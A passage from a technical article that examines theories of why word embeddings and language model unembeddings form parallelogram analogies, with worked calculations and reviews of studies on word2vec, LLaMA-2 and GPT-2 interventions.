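|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.05 | 1.23 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| woman | 1.23 | 2.05 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| king | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.05 | 1.23 |
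| queen | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 2.05 |

Multiplying the entries of the man row by 0.6, 1.67, 0.6 and 1.67 gives the woman row, and the same factors turn the king row into the queen row. But the differences between the rows are not the same, since the first entry falls by 0.82 from man to woman and by 0.18 from king to queen.

Factorising this table gives four coordinates, which a compressed set of vectors includes in order of importance from left to right:

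| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With only the first two coordinates, king and queen have the same vector, and so do man and woman. With three, king − man + woman is (1, 0.8, 0.5), which is exactly queen. With all four, it is (1, 0.8, 0.5, −1.2), which is closer to king (distance 1.28) than to queen (distance 1.6). Adding the fourth coordinate also reduces the cosine between the two gender offsets from 1 to 0.22.

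The PMI table for the same words is

PMI(i, j) = −0.30 + 0.76 rᵢrⱼ + 0.26 gᵢgⱼ

where *r* and *g* are the values for royalty and gender. It has no term for royalty times gender, so extra dimensions cannot spoil the result.

With more attributes of varying strength, the raw table *M* causes problems earlier. Suppose three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The combination of the first two has a strength of 0.72, so it enters the vectors before the third attribute. Vectors that include all three attributes therefore also include this combination, however many dimensions they have.

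### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues compared the two kinds of table using a co-occurrence table of 10,000 words from Wikipedia and the Google analogy set. They added 0.01 to each entry before taking logarithms, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With both tables, analogies began to work with few dimensions, and different relations emerged at different numbers of dimensions. The logarithmic table gave higher accuracy, which levelled off as dimensions were added. This agrees with the model, although logarithms were already known to give better results, and this was one of the facts they set out to explain.

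The model still produces linear analogies when its less realistic assumptions are relaxed. Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes and kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words. This removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table. They also multiplied the entries by random noise. Analogies still worked very well when the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. In a version where an attribute can also be neutral, as gender is for the word "table", the contrast between its two opposite values still has its own direction.

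The independence of the attributes is a stronger assumption. Gender must affect which words appear near "queen" exactly as it affects which words appear near "woman", so the model treats the words that appear near "queen" because of chess, playing cards or rock bands as noise. Korchinski and colleagues list words with several meanings, such as "bank", as a limitation. Without noise, the model predicts equal offsets, but real word2vec offsets for inflections have an average cosine of only about 0.3. The model therefore explains where a shared component could come from, but not why the rest of each offset is so large.

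The model may also explain why analogy tests work better for some relations than others. A regular plural changes little except number, so it comes close to switching one attribute. For France and Paris to form a parallelogram with Japan and Tokyo, each capital would have to share every other attribute with its country. The low pairing consistency of encyclopedic relations suggests that this is often untrue.

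### Removing the pairs from the text

*Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) tested whether word2vec needs sentences that mention both king and queen to learn the relation between them, by removing such sentences from the training text. Korchinski and colleagues report that the analogies survived even when this was done for every pair with the same relation, such as man and woman or actor and actress.

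This is expected under the attribute model. The vector for "queen" reflects how often the word occurs near every other word, including "she", "dress" and "daughter", and its co-occurrence with "king" is only one of those many counts.

Korchinski and colleagues estimate the effect of setting the PMI to zero for every pair of words that differ only in gender, as if those words occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. This changes 2ᵈ entries, one in each row. They estimate that the size of this change is at most about 2^(d/2), while the main directions of the table have sizes of order 2ᵈ. With eight attributes (d = 8), these sizes are about 16 and 256. The estimate for the change is higher than necessary, because changing one entry per row while keeping the table symmetric can shift the sizes of the main directions by no more than the largest change to any entry. The main directions,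 and the vectors built from them, therefore stay nearly the same in a large vocabulary.

They repeated the experiment on the Wikipedia table, setting the entries for the pairs in each relation to zero, and accuracy fell very little. With many dimensions, the vectors begin to include the disturbance, and the analogies eventually fail.

This result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which the distance between king and queen depends directly on how often the two words occur together. If they never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity and the distance should be infinite.

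### What word2vec learns in training

Factorising a table by its main directions is a mathematical procedure, and word2vec is a training process that might end somewhere else. Karkada and colleagues (2025) studied this process in *Closed-form training dynamics reveal learned features and linear structure in word2vec-like models*. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, summarise the result. Such models learn the main directions of a table with the entries

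M*(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together and P_i P_j is the probability expected by chance. In terms of the ratio *M*, this is 2(M − 1)/(M + 1), which is close to log *M* when *M* is near 1. For M = 1.23, both are about 0.21. For M = 10, the formula gives 1.64 and the logarithm 2.30.

The new table, M*, handles words that never occur together better than PMI does. Their PMI is minus infinity but their M* is −2, so missing pairs have a limited effect. However, M* turns products into sums only approximately. In the four-word example, it leaves a small term for royalty times gender, and the cosine between the two gender offsets is 0.81 when all four coordinates are included, compared with 1 for PMI and 0.22 for *M*. Word2vec should therefore produce only approximate parallelograms, even if the attributes are perfectly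 independent.

### Relations that form circles

Some regular relations involve positions on a continuous scale rather than an attribute that is switched on or off. Karkada and colleagues (2026) studied words for such positions, including months, years and places. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together relative to chance depends mainly on the time between them, so the figure is about the same for April and May as for October and November. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the figure largely unchanged.

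They proved that translation symmetry on a repeating scale gives vectors made of sine and cosine waves. For month *m*, the two largest coordinates are

a (cos 30°m, sin 30°m)

which places the twelve months evenly around a circle. Further coordinates contain faster waves with smaller amplitudes. Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve instead. The predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia, as well as vectors from inside text embedding models and large language models.

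On a circle, the offset from each month to the next turns by 30 degrees at every step. The offset from January to February therefore points in exactly the opposite direction to the offset from July to August. Using only the two largest coordinates, with a radius of 1 and January at angle zero, the standard formula gives

February − January + July = (0.87, 0.5) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−1.13, 0.5)

The nearest month is June, at (−0.87, 0.5), while August is at (−0.87, −0.5). The relation is perfectly regular, but a test for parallel offsets would miss it because it is a rotation, the kind of transformation that Ethayarajh proposed for relations in general.

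The circle of months is as robust as the parallelograms. The months still formed a circle in the right order after all co-occurrences between them were removed from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words. This test used vectors with 1,000 dimensions and left out the ambiguous "May". The circle remained, again, because other words carry the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

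An appendix to the paper combines seasonality with binary attributes of the kind that produce parallelograms, and the months still form a circle. Co-occurrence counts can therefore produce parallelograms and circles at once. But the paper's proofs apply only to word vectors. A language model can also use the rest of a sentence to determine whether "May" is a month. When the prompt makes this clear, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer, which co-occurrence counts alone cannot explain.

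## Theories of parallel differences in next-word predictors

A language model predicts the next word from all the text before it, so the explanation of word2vec's parallelograms does not carry over directly. The ratio condition compares how often single words occur near "king" and near "queen". By Bayes' rule, for a neighbour χ,

p(χ | queen) / p(χ | king) = [p(queen | χ) / p(king | χ)] · [p(king) / p(queen)]

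The last factor does not depend on χ. The condition therefore requires each neighbour to shift the odds of queen over king by the same factor as the odds of woman over man. A whole text *x* can take the place of χ:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = log [P(woman | x) / P(man | x)] + k

The constant *k* must be the same for every text. It allows the two pairs to differ in how common their words are overall.

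### From odds to offsets

Write *u* for γ(queen) − γ(king) and *v* for γ(woman) − γ(man). In a model with a softmax output, the two log-odds are λ(x) · u and λ(x) · v, so the condition becomes

λ(x) · (u − v) = k for every text *x*

Suppose first that *k* is zero. Then u − v is at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the offsets are equal. Conversely, equal offsets give equal log-odds in every text. Replacing *v* with βv, for positive β, gives the familiar condition for parallel offsets, that one pair's log-odds are always β times the other's.

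The constant *k* can be nonzero only if all the context vectors lie in a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin. Subtracting the equation for one text from the equation for another removes *k*, so u − v must be perpendicular to every difference between context vectors. If these differences span the space, u equals v and *k* is zero. The context vectors lie in such a hyperplane if, for example, each has 1 as its last entry. The last entry of an unembedding vector is then a fixed bonus for that token, which can reflect how common it is. GPT-2's context vectors also lie in such a hyperplane, because its last normalisation step makes one weighted sum of the entries of λ(x) the same for every text. In such a model, pairs whose log-odds differ by a constant have offsets that differ only along one fixed direction. The same reasoning applies to log-odds that are proportional up to a constant.

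Real text would have to be very regular to satisfy either condition. Equal offsets would require every clue in every text to shift the odds of queen over king by the same factor as the odds of woman over man. Parallel offsets would allow a clue to shift the log-odds 1.5 times as much for queen and king as for woman and man, but only if every other clue did the same.

Text about playing cards violates both conditions. If the odds of "queen" over "king" are 50 to 1 after "the card just above the jack is the" and 1 to 50 after "the card just below the ace is the", the log-odds differ by 7.8 between the two texts. The log-odds of "woman" over "man" should hardly differ, so no choice of β or *k* can reconcile the two. Such conflicts are less visible in word2vec, which pools all the sentences in which "jack" occurs near "queen" or "king", than in a language model, which has to predict correctly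 after each one.

The conditions can therefore hold only approximately, and approximate log-odds say less about angles than exact ones. If e = u − βv is the mismatch between the offsets, the mismatch in log-odds has an average square of

eᵀ S e, where *S* is the average of λ(x) λ(x)ᵀ over texts

If the offsets of two word pairs differ along a direction in which context vectors have small components, that difference barely changes any prediction. The two pairs can therefore have nearly proportional log-odds even when their offsets have low cosine similarity.

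### Words and texts as combinations of concepts

Jiang and colleagues propose a simple model of how regular odds might arise. It has *m* concepts with two values each, and each combination of values corresponds to one word, so there are 2ᵐ words. A text fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The probability of the next word depends only on the concepts the text fixes. Each concept can be on, off or open, so there are 3ᵐ kinds of text.

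The words sit at the corners of a cube, as in the attribute model for word2vec, but here a text that fixes the next word's gender rules out every word of the other gender. In the word2vec model, a shared attribute only makes two words more likely to occur together. Every word and every kind of text also gets its own freely adjustable vector, so no neural network computes a text's vector from its words.

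The first theorem uses only the softmax. If gender is independent of the other concepts, the true odds of female to male are the same in every text that leaves gender open. If the model also reproduces these odds for every pair of words that differ only in gender, then all the gender offsets have the same projection onto the space spanned by the vectors of those texts.

The theorem explains less than it seems to. If male and female words are equally common, the log-odds between them are zero, so the projection that all the offsets share is the zero vector. The theorem leaves out texts that fix gender, because one word of each pair then has probability zero and the log-odds are infinite. But those are the texts in which the offset has to distinguish the two words. The theorem also assumes that queen and king keep their usual odds after a text that has ruled out royalty, where both words have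 probability zero and the data don't determine their odds. Jiang and colleagues themselves call it stringent to require matching log-odds under every possible condition.

They extend the result to concepts that depend on one another. If a concept depends directly on *n* others, the projections of its offsets lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. For instance, if most rulers in the text are men, gender depends on royalty, and the theorem allows two dimensions for gender instead of one. Under the assumption as they state it, however, the projections would still coincide, because the required log-odds depend only on the text, not on the word pair.

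### The pull of gradient descent

For the texts that fix a concept, Jiang and colleagues turn to gradient descent, the method of changing the vectors in small steps that reduce the error. Let *w₁* be the vector of texts that fix the gender as female and *w₀* the vector of texts that fix it as male. For a pair with offset *v*, from the male word to the female one, they study the loss

exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v)

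Each term is the odds of the wrong word over the right one. The softmax never gives a word zero probability, so these odds can always shrink further and the offset keeps growing. Each training step adds a multiple of *w₁* to the offset and subtracts a multiple of *w₀*. All gender pairs share the same two text vectors, so training pushes all their offsets the same way. A known result about this kind of loss implies that the offsets' directions become identical in the limit.

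A two-dimensional example shows how training can align offsets that start in opposite directions. Let w₁ be (1, 0) and w₀ be (−1, 0), and let the two offsets start at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training doesn't change their second entries but raises both first entries to a common value *a*, so their cosine is (a² − 1)/(a² + 1). For small steps, *a* equals log(2t + 1), where *t* is the number of steps times the step size.

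| *t* | *a* | Odds of the right word | Cosine of the offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | −1 |
| 9.5 | 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 74 | 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 11,000 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.98 |

The offsets become more parallel quickly at first and then very slowly. Few clues in real text make the wrong word impossible. Once the model's odds match the frequencies in the text, training stops aligning the offsets, so any remaining differences between them persist.

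A second theorem lets the text vectors change as well. If all the vectors start out orthogonal, with the text vectors equal in length and the offsets equal in length, the offsets align with each other and with w₁ − w₀. This could explain why ordinary cosines gave sensible results in LLaMA-2, even though a model's predictions do not determine its angles. The alignment also gives a reason for independent concepts to have orthogonal offsets. Learning whether a person is royal should not change the odds of female to male, so the gender offset must be orthogonal to the resulting change in the text vector. If that change points the same way as the royalty offset, the gender and royalty offsets are orthogonal.

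Both theorems cover only a small part of training, with one concept and two kinds of text that leave everything else unspecified. Training that involves more concepts can prevent the offsets from being parallel. In an example with three concepts, where training covered only texts about the first two, the offsets for the second concept were parallel among words that shared a value of the first, but not between words with different values of the first.

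### Simulated vocabularies and LLaMA-2

To study the full problem, Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of dependent concepts, with conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. They drew words from these networks, hid some of each word's concepts at random, and trained the vectors to predict the word from the remaining concepts. The table gives average cosines between offsets of the same concept. A text offset is the difference between the vectors of two texts that differ only in that concept.

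| Simulation | Word offsets | Text offsets | Word and text offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7 concepts, trained with the Adam optimiser | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden concepts | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some words and texts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some words and texts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

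The word offsets were almost parallel even though the concepts depended on one another, so independence cannot fully explain the parallelism. Missing combinations of attributes affected the texts more than the words, which is reassuring because real vocabularies have no word for most combinations.

The simulations also favor parallel offsets because the words have no properties apart from the *m* concepts. No additional property, like the rank of a playing card, can make one offset differ from the rest. The vectors have no more dimensions than there are concepts, which also leaves little room for anything the pairs do not share. High cosines under these conditions show that a softmax and gradient descent can produce parallel offsets, but not how parallel they should be in a model trained on real text.

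In LLaMA-2, the agreement is much weaker. One test used pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". The difference between the two context vectors had an average cosine of 0.042 with the unembedding offset of the words that differed, compared with 0.011 for offsets from other sentence pairs. The theory predicts a cosine of 1 in the limit. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of natural language and of large models, and consider the partial alignment strong support for the theory. The effect is in the predicted direction, but its small size suggests that the theory doesn't account for most of what determines these vectors.

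They also compared translated sentences from books. The change in context vector from French to Spanish had the highest cosine similarity with the offsets for the same language pair and related pairs. Any model that predicts Spanish words in Spanish text would show this pattern, as with the French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia.

### What models with the same predictions share

Two runs of gradient descent might produce models with different vectors but the same predictions. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask whether a linear property found in one such model must also appear in the other, even if their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

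The simple case requires the diversity condition, which holds when the context vectors span the whole space and the differences between unembedding vectors do too. If one model meets this condition, an invertible matrix relates its vectors to those of any other model with the same predictions and the same number of dimensions. Offsets that are parallel in the first model are therefore parallel in the second. A model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions should normally meet the condition.

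Without diversity, part of a vector may have no effect on any prediction. Suppose the third entry of every context vector is zero. The offsets (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then give the same log-odds in every text, although their cosine is only 0.41. A second model could drop the third entry and make the same predictions, and its two offsets would be equal. Offsets can therefore be parallel in one model but not in another that makes the same predictions.

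Marconato and colleagues identify the part of the unembedding vectors that predictions depend on, and show that its number of dimensions is the same in all equivalent models. Within this part, two offsets are parallel exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every text. Since the log-odds belong to the predictions, this restricted parallelism holds in all equivalent models or in none. (The proportion may be negative here, so opposite offsets count as parallel, unlike in the definition by Park and colleagues.)

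Their all-or-none theorem concerns questions added to a text. Let *s* be a text and *q* a question such as "What is the written language?" A model represents the question linearly if

λ(s followed by q) = A λ(s) + a

for all texts *s*, at least along the directions that distinguish the possible answers. The matrix *A* and the vector *a* depend on the question but not on the text. Suppose one model has this property, and both the answer directions and the directions that *A* uses in λ(s) lie in the parts that affect predictions. Then every model with the same predictions has the property too. It follows that a linear probe on λ(s) can recover the model's probabilities for the answers in all of these models. Under the diversity condition, the extra requirement is always met.

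Under the theorem, parallel differences depend on a model's predictions rather than on its particular vectors. The theorem does not establish whether all or none of the models that make the same predictions have these differences, which depends on how regular the predictions are. It also requires identical predictions, which real models never have. Marconato and colleagues note that a fixed number of dimensions may be too few to match the text exactly, and that a softmax cannot give impossible sequences a probability of zero. Their proof also assumes that both models use the same tokens. When predictions are close but not identical, the vectors can differ more, because large changes along little-used directions have small effects on the probabilities.

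These results limit what gradient descent can explain. Where the text sets finite odds, a model that predicts well has to match them, so no training method can remove the playing-card component from the offset between king and queen. Gradient descent can still influence angles that the predictions don't determine, components with little effect on the output, and the odds of words that a text practically rules out.

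### Hierarchies predicted from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* takes a different route and predicts part of the unembedding geometry from word counts alone. It assumes that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet. In Wikipedia, the average of M*, the table that approximates what word2vec learns, fell with each step *s* roughly as

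f(s) = 1.97 · e^(−1.235 s)

which is a drop of about 71% per step.

One example is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so each main direction of the table has either the same values on both branches or opposite values. For these seven words, the formula gives four leading directions with sizes of about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and the last two separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Broad distinctions come first because more words contribute to them.

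The paper tested this prediction on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. It compared the space spanned by the first *k* predicted directions with the space spanned by the first *k* directions of the actual vectors. Their overlap score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages *k*/15 for random spaces. Word2vec-style vectors, computed directly from the Wikipedia table, scored well above shuffled words, as did the unembeddings of Gemma-2B, with or without whitening. Both also scored higher than a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree.

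The test was limited because only 21 words had enough descendants to stand at the top of a 15-word tree. With seven-word trees there were 144, and most of them still beat the stricter control. In the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the match was still better than chance but much weaker. The paper acknowledges that its theory does not cover learning in transformers, the kind of network behind these models.

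Vectors built from the fitted formula also reproduced the near-right angles between a parent category and the step to its child. This is weak evidence, because nested word lists tend to produce such angles anyway. The match between the leading directions is better evidence, because the stricter control keeps the same vectors and changes only each word's place in the tree.

But a hierarchy of this kind does not produce parallel offsets. Under the fitted formula, the offset from plant to flower has a cosine of 0.03 with the offset from animal to bird, and the offsets from flower to tree and from bird to fish are exactly orthogonal. Offsets between categories and their members are similarly scattered in static vectors. The Gemma result shows that word counts can predict how unembedding vectors are arranged, but the claim about king and queen also depends on the attribute model, which this test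 did not cover.

### What a transformer adds

The same explanation can account for the component that offsets share in skip-gram and in language models, since both fit dot products to log-odds. If contextual clues to gender shift the odds between the two words in a similar way across many pairs, the offsets of those pairs acquire a common component, however the context vectors are produced. Skip-gram and the simulations by Jiang and colleagues both produce this component without a transformer.

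A rough calculation shows how closely the two cases correspond. If each text changed the probability of every word only slightly, a well-fitted softmax model would satisfy

γ(queen) − γ(king) ≈ C⁻¹ (λ̄_queen − λ̄_king)

where λ̄_queen is the average context vector just before "queen" and *C* is the covariance matrix of context vectors over all texts. The right-hand side is a kind of co-occurrence statistic, with whole texts in place of neighbouring words. Royal courts, card games and rock bands all enter it according to how often they precede each word. The approximation is crude, because a text can easily change a word's probability a thousandfold. But it gives a reason to expect offsets with a shared part and a part specific to each pair, as in word2vec.

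A transformer's context vector can use word order and the meaning of the whole text to tell a card game from a royal court, and it can represent card rank and gender along different directions. Counts from a window of neighbouring words mix these uses together. The transformer's ability to separate them may make the gender component cleaner, but it cannot remove the card component from the offset, because "queen" has only one unembedding vector, which has to give the right score in both kinds of text.

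Predicting the next word also favors different distinctions than predicting words on both sides. Earlier words often determine whether a verb should be "accept" or "accepts", so the change to next-word prediction may benefit grammatical offsets more than factual ones such as country to capital. That would fit the results of the projection test, where most of the concepts that passed were grammatical, although so were most of the concepts tested.

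How much of the parallelism in language models comes from word counts is still an open question. One could build word vectors from the counts and check how well the cosines between their offsets predict the cosines between offsets for the same words in an unembedding table. A second test could predict the unembedding cosines from the correlation between two word pairs' log-odds over many whole texts. If this worked much better than the counts did, the difference would measure what the transformer adds.

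## Experiments that add offsets inside a language model

Finding parallel offsets in an unembedding table does not show that a language model uses them. Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that studies of linear representations often conflate. The first, representation formation, is that the model turns text into a vector that linearly represents a feature. This holds if a fixed matrix and a fixed constant can recover the feature from the vector with an error below a stated limit. The second, representation use, is that the model uses this representation to produce its output. This holds if changing the representation alters the output in the way expected for that feature.

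Suppose two entries of a layer's vector both record whether the text is about a woman, but later layers respond only to the first. A linear probe can recover gender perfectly from the second entry, yet adding any amount to that entry leaves the output unchanged. Edits can also mislead, because a large addition may create a vector that no text would produce, and the output may then change for reasons that play no part in ordinary predictions. Lee and colleagues say that a model uses a linear representation only if both the probe and the edit succeed. They also limit each claim to one model, layer, feature and set of texts.

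### Adding the male-female direction to context vectors

Park and colleagues tested use at the last layer of LLaMA-2. They took a concept's average unembedding offset γ̄_W, scaled to length one, converted it into a context direction with the matrix behind the causal inner product, and added a multiple of the result to the context vector:

λ(x) → λ(x) + α Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_W

Park and colleagues varied the strength α from 0 to 0.4. They used ChatGPT-4 to write prompts that should continue with "king", such as "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary", and kept 15 for which "king" was the model's most probable next word. For each prompt, they tracked the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king", using each of the 27 concept directions in turn.

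Adding the male→female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and hardly changed those of "King" over "king". Adding the direction from lower case to capitals raised the second and hardly changed the first, and adding the French→Spanish direction changed neither. The operation is a geometric translation, since it adds the same vector whatever the text.

The 15 prompts provide less evidence than their number suggests. The log-odds are a dot product with the context vector, so the intervention changes them by

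α γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ(queen) − γ(king))

This expression does not contain the text *x*, so the shift must be exactly the same for every prompt, and one could calculate it from the unembedding table without running the model. It equals α times the projection of the king-queen offset onto the concept's direction, and this projection also underlies the parallelism experiment. A projection of 15 gives a shift of 6 at full strength, which multiplies the odds of "queen" over "king" by about 400.

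The parallelism experiment left the tested pair out of the average, but the intervention used the average of all the pairs. If king and queen are among the 11 male-female pairs, as seems likely, their own offset is part of the direction. Suppose the 11 offsets were all at right angles to one another and each had the length of a typical random difference, about 90 after whitening. Each would still project 90/√11, or 27, onto their average, enough to shift the log-odds by 11. The rise of "queen" over "king" therefore doesn't show that gender pairs share a direction. The log-odds that stayed about the same are also weak evidence, because a random direction would typically move them by only about 0.6.

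The ranking of the whole vocabulary does depend on the prompt. Park and colleagues list the top words for three prompts.

| Prompt | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

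The token "em" begins words such as "emperor". In the third prompt, "her" already ranked fourth before the intervention, probably as the start of "hereditary". The intervention seems to have raised it because the same token is also the pronoun, although a pronoun makes no sense there. "Women" and "female" also entered the top five for some prompts. Neither is likely to be on the list of pairs, so their rise is better evidence of a shared female component than the rise of "queen" is.

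At the last layer, information that can be read from the vector is almost always also used, because only the dot product and the softmax remain. Adding any vector that is not at right angles to a word pair's offset will change that pair's log-odds. If the same vector were added ten layers earlier, it would go through several more rounds of non-linear processing, which could amplify, redirect or cancel it. The last-layer theory does not cover those earlier layers. Probes often work best there, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

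### From Poland to Warsaw in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for additions that a model makes by itself. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Multiplying the running vector by the unembedding table before the last layer shows which token scores highest at that point.

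They did this for nine tasks and focused on three: naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalising colour words, and putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. In most models, the running vector at first gave the highest score to the word in the question, such as "Poland", then switched abruptly to the answer, "Warsaw", about two-thirds of the way through the network.

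GPT-2 Medium switched from Poland to Warsaw when the feed-forward network of layer 19 added its output. Merullo and colleagues saved that output vector and inserted it into texts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Without the intervention, the model would continue the pattern with "China". They replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector and checked whether "Beijing" became more likely. They did the same with one vector for capitalisation and one for the past tense.

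| Task | Right answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalisation | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

On average, the right capital rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd. A vector taken from a single prompt also worked for other countries and in meaningless text, which is strong evidence that the later layers respond to it. Adding the vector is a translation, as in the parallelogram. In the larger GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalisation but had smaller effects on the other two tasks.

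When the intervention failed, the top token usually remained the word in the prompt, just as the literal analogy formula usually returns the third word of the question. Other failures produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. These errors suggest a simple account of the successes. Suppose that the saved vector raises the score of every capital by 10 and leaves all other words alone:

| Word | Score before | Score after |
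|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | 12 |
| Beijing | 8 | 18 |
| Tokyo | 5 | 15 |

The invented scores give the right answer even though the added vector contains nothing about which capital belongs to which country. The running vector already contains that information, and it scores Beijing above Tokyo because it represents China. Averaged offsets in static vectors have the same problem. The intervention shows that GPT-2 can turn a country into its capital by addition, but this doesn't require the offsets between individual pairs to be parallel.

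Merullo and colleagues found the additive mechanism only in one-to-one relations. They tried six further tasks, and it did not appear in the three that were many-to-one or many-to-many. The model also seems to use the mechanism to recall information from training rather than to copy it from the prompt. When the prompt already contained the answer, removing a group of feed-forward networks hurt performance comparatively little.

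### A one-layer transformer that learns to add

A trained model's training history is hard to reconstruct, so Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models on an artificial world. It has two sets of ten entities, with the same network of relations within each set. Each entity has a counterpart in the other set, and a special token *f* prompts the model to name it. The training data include facts within each set, such as "entity 3, relation 17, entity 8", and most of the counterpart pairs. The models are tested on the remaining pairs, which they can complete only from the entity's role in the network.

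Their default model had one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two relations, and only later completed the analogies. It did not learn to complete them when there were only 100 kinds of relation instead of the default 10,000, or when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was very strong. Wider models did not always do better. The default test had only one pair per run, because 10% of the ten entity pairs were withheld, though Minegishi and colleagues also varied the number of entities and the share withheld.

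As the analogies began to work, the vector for *f* became more parallel to the difference

(unembedding vector of the counterpart) − (input embedding of the entity)

The model therefore moved towards a translation, entity + *f* ≈ counterpart. Here *f* is approximately the difference between the entity's vector in the input table and the counterpart's vector in the output table, so it is not an offset within either table. The architecture favours addition because the running vector at the position of *f* starts as the embedding of *f*, and attention adds information about the entity to it.

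The vectors of counterparts had also moved closer together before the analogies worked. Minegishi and colleagues gave a similar puzzle in the prompt to Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and looked for the same change. Counterparts moved closer together in the later layers, at about the point where the probability of the right answer rose. But closeness between the third word and the answer also inflates completion scores in static vectors, so it is not evidence that Gemma-2 adds an offset. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their findings about mechanisms are mainly correlational and call for more direct interventions.

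### Arithmetic after a linear map

Offsets may be more consistent in one part of a model's vectors than in the whole. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for such parts in Llama-2-7b using attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its literal tokens. Feucht and colleagues used the concept heads' weights to transform the model's hidden states, the running vectors at its intermediate layers, before doing the arithmetic. The nearest word was then correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed states. For example, Athens − Greece + China gave Beijing. The token heads' weights allowed operations on word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

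If *L* is the matrix that transforms the states, the computed point is

L b − L a + L c = L(b − a + c)

The analogy is still a translation, but *L* determines which differences between words count. Two offsets become parallel if they share a component and differ only along directions that *L* removes. Liu and colleagues improved GloVe in a similar way, but they fitted their transformation to analogies. *L* comes from weights that the model already uses for copying, so it is less likely to have simply learned the test.

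The transformation may bring China closer to Beijing, which would raise the nearest-neighbour score even if the offsets were no better aligned. This could explain part of the rise from 47% to 80%. Comparing correct with shuffled pairs before and after the transformation would separate the two effects. The score is computed from the vectors rather than the model's output, so it does not show that the model performs this arithmetic when it names a capital.

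### Relations as matrices

Adding the same offset to two different vectors preserves the difference between them. If Miles Davis and another trumpeter have different vectors, the results will also differ, although the answer to "plays the" is "trumpet" for both. Multiplying by a matrix can reduce that difference to zero. This limitation of addition may be why Merullo and colleagues found their additive mechanism only in one-to-one relations.

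Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the more general operation. They took the vector *s* of a subject such as Miles Davis from an intermediate layer and tried to predict *o*, the last-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet":

o ≈ β W s + b

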